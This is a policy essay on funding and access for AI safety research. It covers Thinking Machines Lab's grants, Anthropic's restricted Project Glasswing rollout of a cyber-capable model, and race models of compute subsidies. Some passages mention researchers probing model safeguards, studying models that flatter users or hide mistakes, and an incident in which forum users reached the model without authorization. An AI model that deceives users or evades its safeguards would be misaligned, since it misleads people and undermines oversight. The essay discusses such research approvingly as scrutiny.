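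Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, filled part of this gap in 2026 with grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. The grants support safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests projects that would be difficult without fine-tuning. One is to train a model to defend computer systems and measure how much better it also becomes at attacking them. Another is to build safeguards that survive when somebody retrains the model to remove them.

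Applying for Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* took little work. The lab asked for a one-page summary and the team's CVs, and promised a review within a week of the 25 September deadline. Successful teams get up to six months of model access and support. One criterion was whether a proposed test measures what it is meant to, which is sensible because many safety tests mostly track capability.

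Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* requires recipients to get the company's written approval before they publish work that uses its materials or mentions it. The company also gets a permanent licence to use the results for any legal purpose, including training its own models. It encourages publication, requires an open licence for published work, and has good reasons to check papers for dangerous details. But the terms set no deadline for approval and don't specify grounds for refusal, so the company could hold back a paper about flaws in its own model. Most government employees can't apply, which excludes the staff of public testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

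The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, is a public alternative for studying activations. NSF funds it, and it uses the DeltaAI supercomputer and NAIRR resources. The service keeps models running, and researchers send instructions to read or change a model's activations as it works. Sharing a running model saves a lot of hardware. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need more than ten 80-gigabyte H100s just to load it. Eleven would cost about $22,000 a month at the October 2026 rate, even if the laboratory used them for only a few hours a week.

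Researchers don't need an AI company's approval to run a project on the Fabric, but the Fabric can offer only models whose weights it can obtain. It is useful for studying how language models work in general, but researchers can't use it to find out why the latest closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic misled a user.

### Project Glasswing

The largest recent test of targeting by trustworthiness began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same ability would help criminals break into unrepaired systems. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave chosen organisations access so they could fix their software first.

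Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised up to $100 million of credits to the organisations it gave model access. These were its launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Across about 50 organisations, the credits averaged up to $2 million each, or 2,000 times a typical researcher award.

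In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic therefore chose partners based on both how much good access would do and how safely they could handle it.

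Choosing a few large recipients makes more sense for software than it does for most subsidies, because a hospital without access to the model still benefits when its supplier fixes a flaw and sends out an update. The hospital loses more from being excluded if its own staff wrote the vulnerable code or if nobody installs the update.

The early partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic soon concluded that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Giving discounted compute to a firm that is short of engineers creates much the same problem. At launch, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits but only $4 million in cash donations to open-source security groups, many of whose projects depend on volunteers. Giving a larger share in cash might have got more flaws repaired.

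### Who was left out?

The first complaints came from banks and Europe. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that large American banks got access first, and that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it, partly to keep competition fair. CEPA's opinion piece *Europe Should Blame Itself For Its Mythos Exclusion* notes that Europe at first had no institutional access. The Linux Foundation, itself a launch partner, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that access should be spread evenly among people who maintain software, not limited to organisations with money and staff.

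Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Outsiders might suspect favouritism because the launch list includes Google and Amazon, which invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Both companies also run a good part of the world's software, so almost any reasonable rule would have included them. But Anthropic published no scores or ranking that a rejected company could use to check the decision.

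In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was concerned about security and feared that Anthropic had too little compute to serve everyone. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

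The June export order then made access depend on nationality. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had reportedly gained access to the Mythos preview on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA had lost access by 19 June, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos still had it. The US government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of the month, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). ENISA lost access even though it had become no less trustworthy, so an organisation that builds its defences around a foreign company's model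 has to trust that company's government as well as the company.

### How access widened

Anthropic widened access partly by giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but couldn't give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because the user gets a repair but can't ask for a way to exploit the flaw. The company also promised $35 million of credits for open-source security, this time emphasizing repairs.

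In October, Anthropic opened direct access to far more people through three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Higher tiers remove more of the safeguards that block security work.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | None by default | Two days |
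| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Most of the evidence is easy to check. A firm that carries out test attacks for clients can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without accreditation can instead show that it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Allowing this alternative means fewer suitable firms are wrongly excluded, though an excellent firm founded six months ago would still have to wait.

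The top tier is harder for newcomers to enter. Anthropic says it examines each applicant in depth with the US government, but existing Glasswing members join without another review for current models. The organisations it chose in a hurry in the spring therefore keep an advantage over equally suitable ones that apply now.

OpenAI also subsidises access to its Daybreak security service. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites requests from critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers, a list that reflects both purpose and need.

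### More scrutiny or fewer leaks?

Broad access lets more people look for problems. If each outside team has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in a model, the chance that at least one team finds it is 18% with ten teams and 87% with a hundred. The gain from adding teams is smaller if they run similar tests, so a company that wants scrutiny should also want teams that test in different ways.

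The same arithmetic supports restricting access. Suppose each organisation with access to a dangerous model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting an attacker use it. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced security tools, so a short list of trusted partners can only be temporary.

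Restricting access didn't keep everyone out, even at the start. A handful of people in a private online forum reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's habits. They apparently didn't use it for attacks. Careful vetting of the 50 participants couldn't have prevented this, because the weak point was in Anthropic's own supply chain. No one has reported that the group stole the model's weights. Stolen weights would be much worse, because the owner couldn't monitor how the thief used the model or switch it off.

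A delay can still be very valuable. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. If partners fix a flaw in a widely used program in that time, criminals who later get a similar model will have one fewer flaw to find. The restriction achieves much less if the list of unfixed flaws keeps growing.

Most safety researchers don't need access to a model's dangerous capabilities. Someone who studies whether a model flatters its users or hides its mistakes can use the public version with its hacking safeguards on. It makes sense to give nearly everyone who asks access to that version, and to closely screen only people who want the safeguards off. A company that cites the risk of cyberattacks to refuse a study of flattery has some other reason for refusing.

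### Can companies choose their own examiners?

A company that picks its own testers can shape the results even if every tester is honest. As with company fellowships, it can favour convenient topics and friendly researchers, and applicants who expect this may soften their proposals.

Researchers who receive free credits through Anthropic's researcher programme must follow the company's usage policy, even if their research consists of trying to make the model break its rules. Those who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption. This is a practical way to establish trust, since the employee knows the work, but it excludes critics who have no such contact. Anthropic refers people who study ways around its safeguards to its bug bounty, which pays for such discoveries. The bounty gives researchers without contacts another option, although the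 company decides which discoveries count, and for one round it asked experienced testers to apply for an invitation.

In the companies' defence, anyone can buy access to a public model and publish what they find, so being refused $1,000 of free access rarely stops a study. Company control matters much more for unreleased models, internal activations and versions without safeguards, which researchers can't buy. These are also the requests that companies can most plausibly refuse on security grounds, and outsiders find it hardest to tell whether security is the real reason.

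One way to test for bias in how a company selects testers would be to let it choose half of them and draw the other half at random from qualified applicants. If the second group reported many more serious problems, that would suggest the company's choices were biased. No AI company appears to have published such a comparison.

Companies could also delegate the vetting of researchers to trusted universities or other independent bodies, as Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of colleagues suggested in 2024. The University of Oxford already does this on a modest scale, offering its own researchers up to $50 of OpenAI access for six months without OpenAI having to approve each idea. A university that vetted access to a model as sensitive as Mythos would also have to share responsibility for a leak, and many would refuse.

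Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. It would still depend on the company for the model, so it would need an agreement on which versions it can offer and for how long. Letting one government choose who gets access would solve less, because a government can quickly drop foreign defenders for reasons unrelated to their work, as the June order showed.

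### Permission to break the rules

Credits are of little use to a researcher if the company closes their account during an experiment. Testing a safeguard usually means asking the model for something forbidden, so automated monitoring can flag the test as an attack. OpenAI tells researchers whose accounts it has suspended to appeal, which may restore the account but won't make up for weeks lost before a conference deadline.

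Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for people who study companies' models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers. They would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts, or at least to give reasons and a fair appeal if they do suspend an account. Unlike an exemption for collaborators, the safe harbor would cover researchers the company hadn't chosen.

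Researchers already have some legal protection in the United States, where the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring charges under the main computer-hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a study of whether a model discriminates or deceives, and it doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

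Registering studies in advance would largely prevent people caught misusing a model from falsely claiming to be researchers. A researcher could tell an independent body which account they will use, which safeguards they will test and when they will stop. Someone who asks for a working weapon design and produces a research plan only afterwards would get no protection. The body could keep the plan confidential until the study ends, so that the company can't adjust its model before then.

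## Would subsidising particular developers make AI safer?

Outside researchers can test a developer's model, but the developer decides how much compute goes into making its next model safe. A government might try to influence that decision by giving compute to a developer it trusts or making compute cheaper for all developers. Either could backfire, because a subsidy to one developer also changes what its rivals do. The evidence so far is mostly theoretical.

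### A race in two equations

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled rival developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Two equations describe what each developer gets for its compute:

*p* = *B* · *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

*s* = *A* · *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · *p*<sup>−θ</sup>

In the first, *X*<sub>p</sub> is the compute spent on performance and *p* is the resulting performance. *B* measures how good the developer is at turning compute into performance. The exponent β means that 1% more compute gives about β% more performance.

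In the second, *X*<sub>s</sub> is the compute spent on safety, *s* is the level of safety, and *A* and α play the same roles as *B* and β do for performance. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as a system improves. With safety compute unchanged, 1% more performance lowers *s* by about θ%. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

The safety level *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% probability.

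A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' combined performance. The winner collects a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody collects and every developer is harmed. In the main version, any developer can cause the disaster, so two developers that are each 90% safe have an 81% chance of a safe outcome. In another version, only the winner can cause it. In both, a developer that moves compute from performance to safety gives up some of its chance of winning, while its rivals share the benefit of the added safety.

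### When compute gets cheaper for everyone

Putting the first equation into the second shows how safety depends on the two kinds of compute:

*s* = *A* · *B*<sup>−θ</sup> · *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> · *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>−θβ</sup>

Doubling safety compute multiplies *s* by 2<sup>α</sup> and doubling performance compute multiplies it by 2<sup>−θβ</sup>, so doubling both multiplies it by 2<sup>α−θβ</sup>.

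Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling compute doubles performance. If θ is 0.5, doubling everything multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.19, and a developer that was 90% safe becomes 91.5% safe. If θ is 2, it multiplies the odds by about 0.71, and the same developer becomes 86.4% safe instead. The break-even point is θ = α/β, which is 1 here.

At a θ of 2, a developer that doubled its performance compute could keep its safety level by quadrupling its safety compute rather than just doubling it. But Jensen and colleagues found that competing developers don't compensate enough. In the cases they tested with identical developers, cheaper compute made disaster more likely exactly when θ was above α/β. Above that threshold, a tax on compute would do more for safety than a subsidy.

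Nobody has measured θ for AI as a whole, and it probably differs from one danger to another. Buyers of self-driving cars want safety as well as performance, which would keep θ low. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a similar pressure from business customers, who bear costs when an AI model is unsafe and will pay its provider more for a safer one. In the paper's analysis, competition among these customers generally increases spending on safety. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. The benchmark results that Ren and colleagues collected are also mixed, since more capable models avoided common misconceptions more often but knew more that would help someone make a biological weapon.

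So a scheme that gives credits to every AI developer could reduce some risks and increase others. The possible increase is a weak objection to giving a university 10,000 GPU-hours, because that amount will hardly affect the race between leading companies. It is a stronger objection to a national programme that makes compute cheaper for those companies.

### Backing one developer to win

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a government can make disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving a single developer cheap enough compute. The other developers become practically unable to compete. The favoured developer can then stop worrying about performance and use its compute for safety, which it will want to do as long as it would lose something in a disaster.

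A smaller subsidy to the same developer can reduce safety. Unless θ is fairly low, safety at first falls as the favoured developer's price falls, and recovers only when the discount becomes very large. A government that started such a programme but lost the political will or funding to continue could therefore make the race more dangerous.

Few governments could afford to subsidise one developer until its rivals gave up. In the model's examples of ordinary subsidies, the favoured developer pays half of what its rival pays. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that rate, halving the bill would cost about $9 billion a year, even if the company bought no more compute at the lower price. Making OpenAI and Google give up would cost far more.

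The result also depends on the prize being the same size however good the winner's system is. A company that expects a better system to earn more money, or that wants to build it sooner for its own reasons, would keep improving performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

This would also concentrate power in one firm, which the model doesn't account for. It measures only disasters, so a world with one dominant AI company counts as a success in the model if that company avoids an accident. The public would depend on the company's own judgement of what was safe, and there would be no comparable developer to hire its critics or offer an alternative. The government would also struggle to withdraw its support, since that would restart the race.

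### Backing the better developer, or the more careful one

With a moderate subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues modelled a case in which one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute as its rival, and either can cause a disaster. When θ is low, helping the stronger developer is worse than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is moderately high, both developers are already reluctant to spend on safety, and helping the stronger one is best because a larger lead lets it be more careful. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither is best.

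If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is better than subsidising the weaker one whenever θ is above −1. At a very high θ, though, subsidising neither is better still.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round a player could choose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. They also chose it more often after their opponent had.

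This evidence is suggestive at best. Both predictions registered in advance failed, and Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only when they explored the data afterwards. The link with race position was barely significant in one version of their full analysis and not significant in another. In addition, an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

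Many funders would rather choose a developer for its attitude than for its skill. Suppose two developers are equally good at safety work, but one correctly believes that safety is difficult while the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better when the other is complacent enough. When the difference between them is smaller, subsidising the complacent developer can be safer. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one isn't reliably better even when the difference is large, probably because its success doesn't stop its rival from having an accident.

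Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the careful developer as the one that would suffer more from a disaster. Subsidising the less careful developer was then better for many values of the other parameters. A careful developer that falls behind won't give up much safety to catch up, but a reckless one will, so putting the reckless one ahead removes some of its reason to take risks. In one example, this held at every value of θ they showed. In another, where safety was cheaper and performance research was less productive, subsidising the careful developer was better when θ was high.

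A funder can't see θ, and it can't easily tell whether a company's public worry about safety reflects what the company believes, what it fears losing or what its customers like to hear. These results therefore don't tell a funder which developer to support, but they do undermine the common assumption that funding the most safety-minded company must make the race safer. An organisation that cared only about safety, and not about winning, would be an exception because it wouldn't respond to competition in this way.

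### What the race model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations algebraically, so they had a computer repeatedly calculate each developer's best response to the others until no developer wanted to change. They accepted a claim if it held at every combination of parameters they tried. The claims are therefore well tested but unproven, and exceptions could exist between the tested combinations. In the model, developers also choose only once, use no input except compute, and know one another's abilities and beliefs.

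Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race either. In reality, a subsidy may determine whether there is another competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests how much this could matter. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, while all developers share the risk.

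*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a worked example of how the number of developers affects risk. With three developers, each puts half its compute into capability research, and the assumed probability of catastrophe is 75%. With two, the research share falls to 11% and the risk to 53%. With four, the share rises to 95% and the risk to 81%. A government that used subsidies to turn a new company into a leading developer could therefore make everyone less safe, even if the newcomer was as careful as the rest. India's support for a few model developers is much too small to have this effect.

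Subsidies could also disrupt a pause that developers would have chosen themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without government intervention. If the two are level, both pause as long as their systems aren't too far ahead of what safety research can handle, and otherwise they race. A subsidy to only one of them would put it ahead, so they would no longer be level.

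### Requiring safety work instead of paying for it

A government could instead require every leading developer to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety. This costs taxpayers little and gives no company an advantage over the others. But companies can respond to the requirement, as Gan's three-developer race shows.

| Rule | Share of compute used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
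|---|---|---|
| No rule (safety gets 5%) | 50% | 75% |
| Every developer gives safety 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Every developer gives safety 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| One developer limits capability research to 5% | 5% for that one, 44% for the others | 65% |
| Every developer limits capability research to 5% | 5% | 40% |

In this model, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes safety research about 1.6 times as productive. Interpolating between Gan's other figures suggests that the risk would have fallen to roughly 46% if developers had kept half their compute in capability research. The risk falls only to 53.6% because safer systems make hurrying less dangerous, so developers race faster.

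The 25% row probably exaggerates this response. With 25% of compute in safety and 75% in capability research, no compute is left to serve customers. Developers in the model accept this because their payoff depends only on what they are worth at the end of the race, not on what they earn during it. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and would be very reluctant to stop serving its customers.

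The AI Futures Project would prevent the response directly by adding a minimum share for customers. Its example gives at least 70% of compute to outside customers and 25% to safety, so capability research gets at most 5%. The last row of the table suggests that most of the benefit would come from that limit, since a 5% cap on capability research reduces the risk to 40% even when safety gets no extra compute. The rule has to bind every developer, because the risk falls by only 10 percentage points, instead of 35, when a single developer accepts the limit.

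Companies could also meet the proposed safety minimum by donating compute to independent safety organisations, which would make the requirement a compute subsidy that developers pay for. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, 25% would have been worth $2.2 billion over those six months. The 5% that the AI Futures Project suggests starting with would have been worth about $450 million, more than ten times the £27 million that Britain's Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

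A minimum share is the same however dangerous a company's systems are, and it may lead to a lot of poor research if there aren't enough good safety projects or people to run them. IFP, an American think tank, proposes something between a subsidy and a permanent requirement. The government would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Incentives would begin to move a developer's resources towards safety research or serving more users only when it crossed that threshold.

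### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A developer required to devote a share of its compute to safety must take it from either capability research or serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these options for a single regulated developer. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and at full speed it would complete the same transition in 18 months, again with an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. The regulator wants to reduce that risk as far as possible without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over those 18 months, or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year.

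On balance, a unit of compute moved to safety research removes 25% more risk if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety research more time before each dangerous stage, whereas taking it from customers leaves the timetable unchanged.

Delay also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the half of the compute that capability research uses, which is freed once the transition is complete. If customers can use all of that freed compute at once, they lose 68% more in services when a unit is taken from research than when it is taken from them directly. That is too large a loss for 25% more safety, so the compute should come from customers. If customers can't use any of the freed compute, they lose about 6% less when the unit is taken from research,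 and doing so still removes more risk, so capability research should contribute too.

Customers are the cheaper source of funding if they would receive more than 63.5% of the company's compute after the transition, and capability research is cheaper if they would receive less. In Gan's two main cases, customers receive 95% and 45%.

Moving compute from customers to safety at a constant rate raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%. If the developer instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share as it goes, the risk falls to 51% with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. All these figures depend on the assumed starting risk and on the danger ending when the transition does.

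The threshold is very sensitive to Gan's assumption about how quickly each extra unit of service loses value to customers. If the value falls faster than Gan assumes, the threshold can rise above 100%, and capability research should then contribute compute whatever happens afterwards. If the value falls more slowly, the threshold can drop to 43%. Capability research should also contribute if it already uses more than 64% of the company's compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The rest covers free users and internal use as well as research, so capability research may or may not exceed 64%. But Anthropic also had more customer demand than it could serve, which strengthens the case for taking the compute from research.

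A public subsidy would make the taxpayer a third source of compute for safety research, which Gan doesn't consider. This looks attractive because neither customers nor researchers would have to give anything up, but it also means that capability research would continue at full speed and safety research would gain no extra time. Gan's model also leaves out rival developers and assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the company divides its compute.

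### Can a subsidy be tied to safety work?

A government could offer a developer compute on condition that the developer uses it only for safety work. The developer could meet this condition without doing any more safety work than before, by using the subsidised compute for safety work it would have done anyway.

Suppose a developer uses 10 units of its own compute for safety and 100 for performance, and the government gives it 10 more for safety. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, as in the earlier example, doubling its safety compute would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 92.7%. But the developer could run its existing safety work on the government's 10 units and move its own 10 to performance, which would lower the chance from 90% to 89.1%. An auditor who checked only the government's units would miss this, because they would all be running safety research.

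Full displacement of this kind reduces safety whenever θ is above zero, because safety compute stays the same while the system gets more powerful. If displacement is only partial, the grant in this example still improves safety unless the developer moves more than about 83% of its value into performance.

A large AI company can easily move compute like this. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's share-offering documents describe its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and don't disclose how the company decides to divide it. Gan adds that the company assesses its compute as a whole, not by workload. Anthropic has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute, but it based that figure on best-effort labels for a single week.

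The obvious remedy is to require the developer to maintain its own safety spending and add the grant on top, but this requires an accurate figure for what it already spends. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in half a year. An error of two percentage points in its estimate of the share spent on safety would be almost $120 million, more than most governments would consider giving.

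The starting figure also goes out of date. If a developer's compute quadruples in a year and it keeps the same share in safety, its safety work rises from 10 units to 40, so requiring last year's 10 plus the government's 10 would have no effect. The condition should therefore set the share of the company's total compute, including the grant, that goes to safety. The government would then be enforcing a required safety share and paying the company to accept it. The rule would work because of the enforcement rather than the payment, but the payment may still be worthwhile if it persuades companies to open their records voluntarily.

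Setting the safety requirement as a share of total compute stops a developer from quietly moving its own compute out of safety, but not from calling other work safety research. Auditors would have to decide what counts as safety research, as any safety funder does, and they would know less about the work than the company. The AI Futures Project proposes to avoid most of these judgements by making companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their required safety compute. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

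This incentive is clever, but developers might keep their newest models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety work less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some redactions. It would also start the requirement at about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it towards 25% only if the research proved useful.

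Publication alone can't show what a developer does with the rest of its compute, so someone would still need to inspect the company's records. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six ways to slow a leading developer and lists what inspectors would need to verify for each. Even a pause on capability research that let safety work continue would require them to confirm that the compute set aside for safety was used for safety research.

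A funder can avoid much of this by giving the compute to independent safety researchers, who aren't in the race and have no capability programme to expand. Developers can still respond to the researchers' discoveries by speeding up. In Gan's model of the race, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers didn't change their speed. Because they do speed up, the risk falls only to 66%, about three-quarters of the reduction that would otherwise occur.
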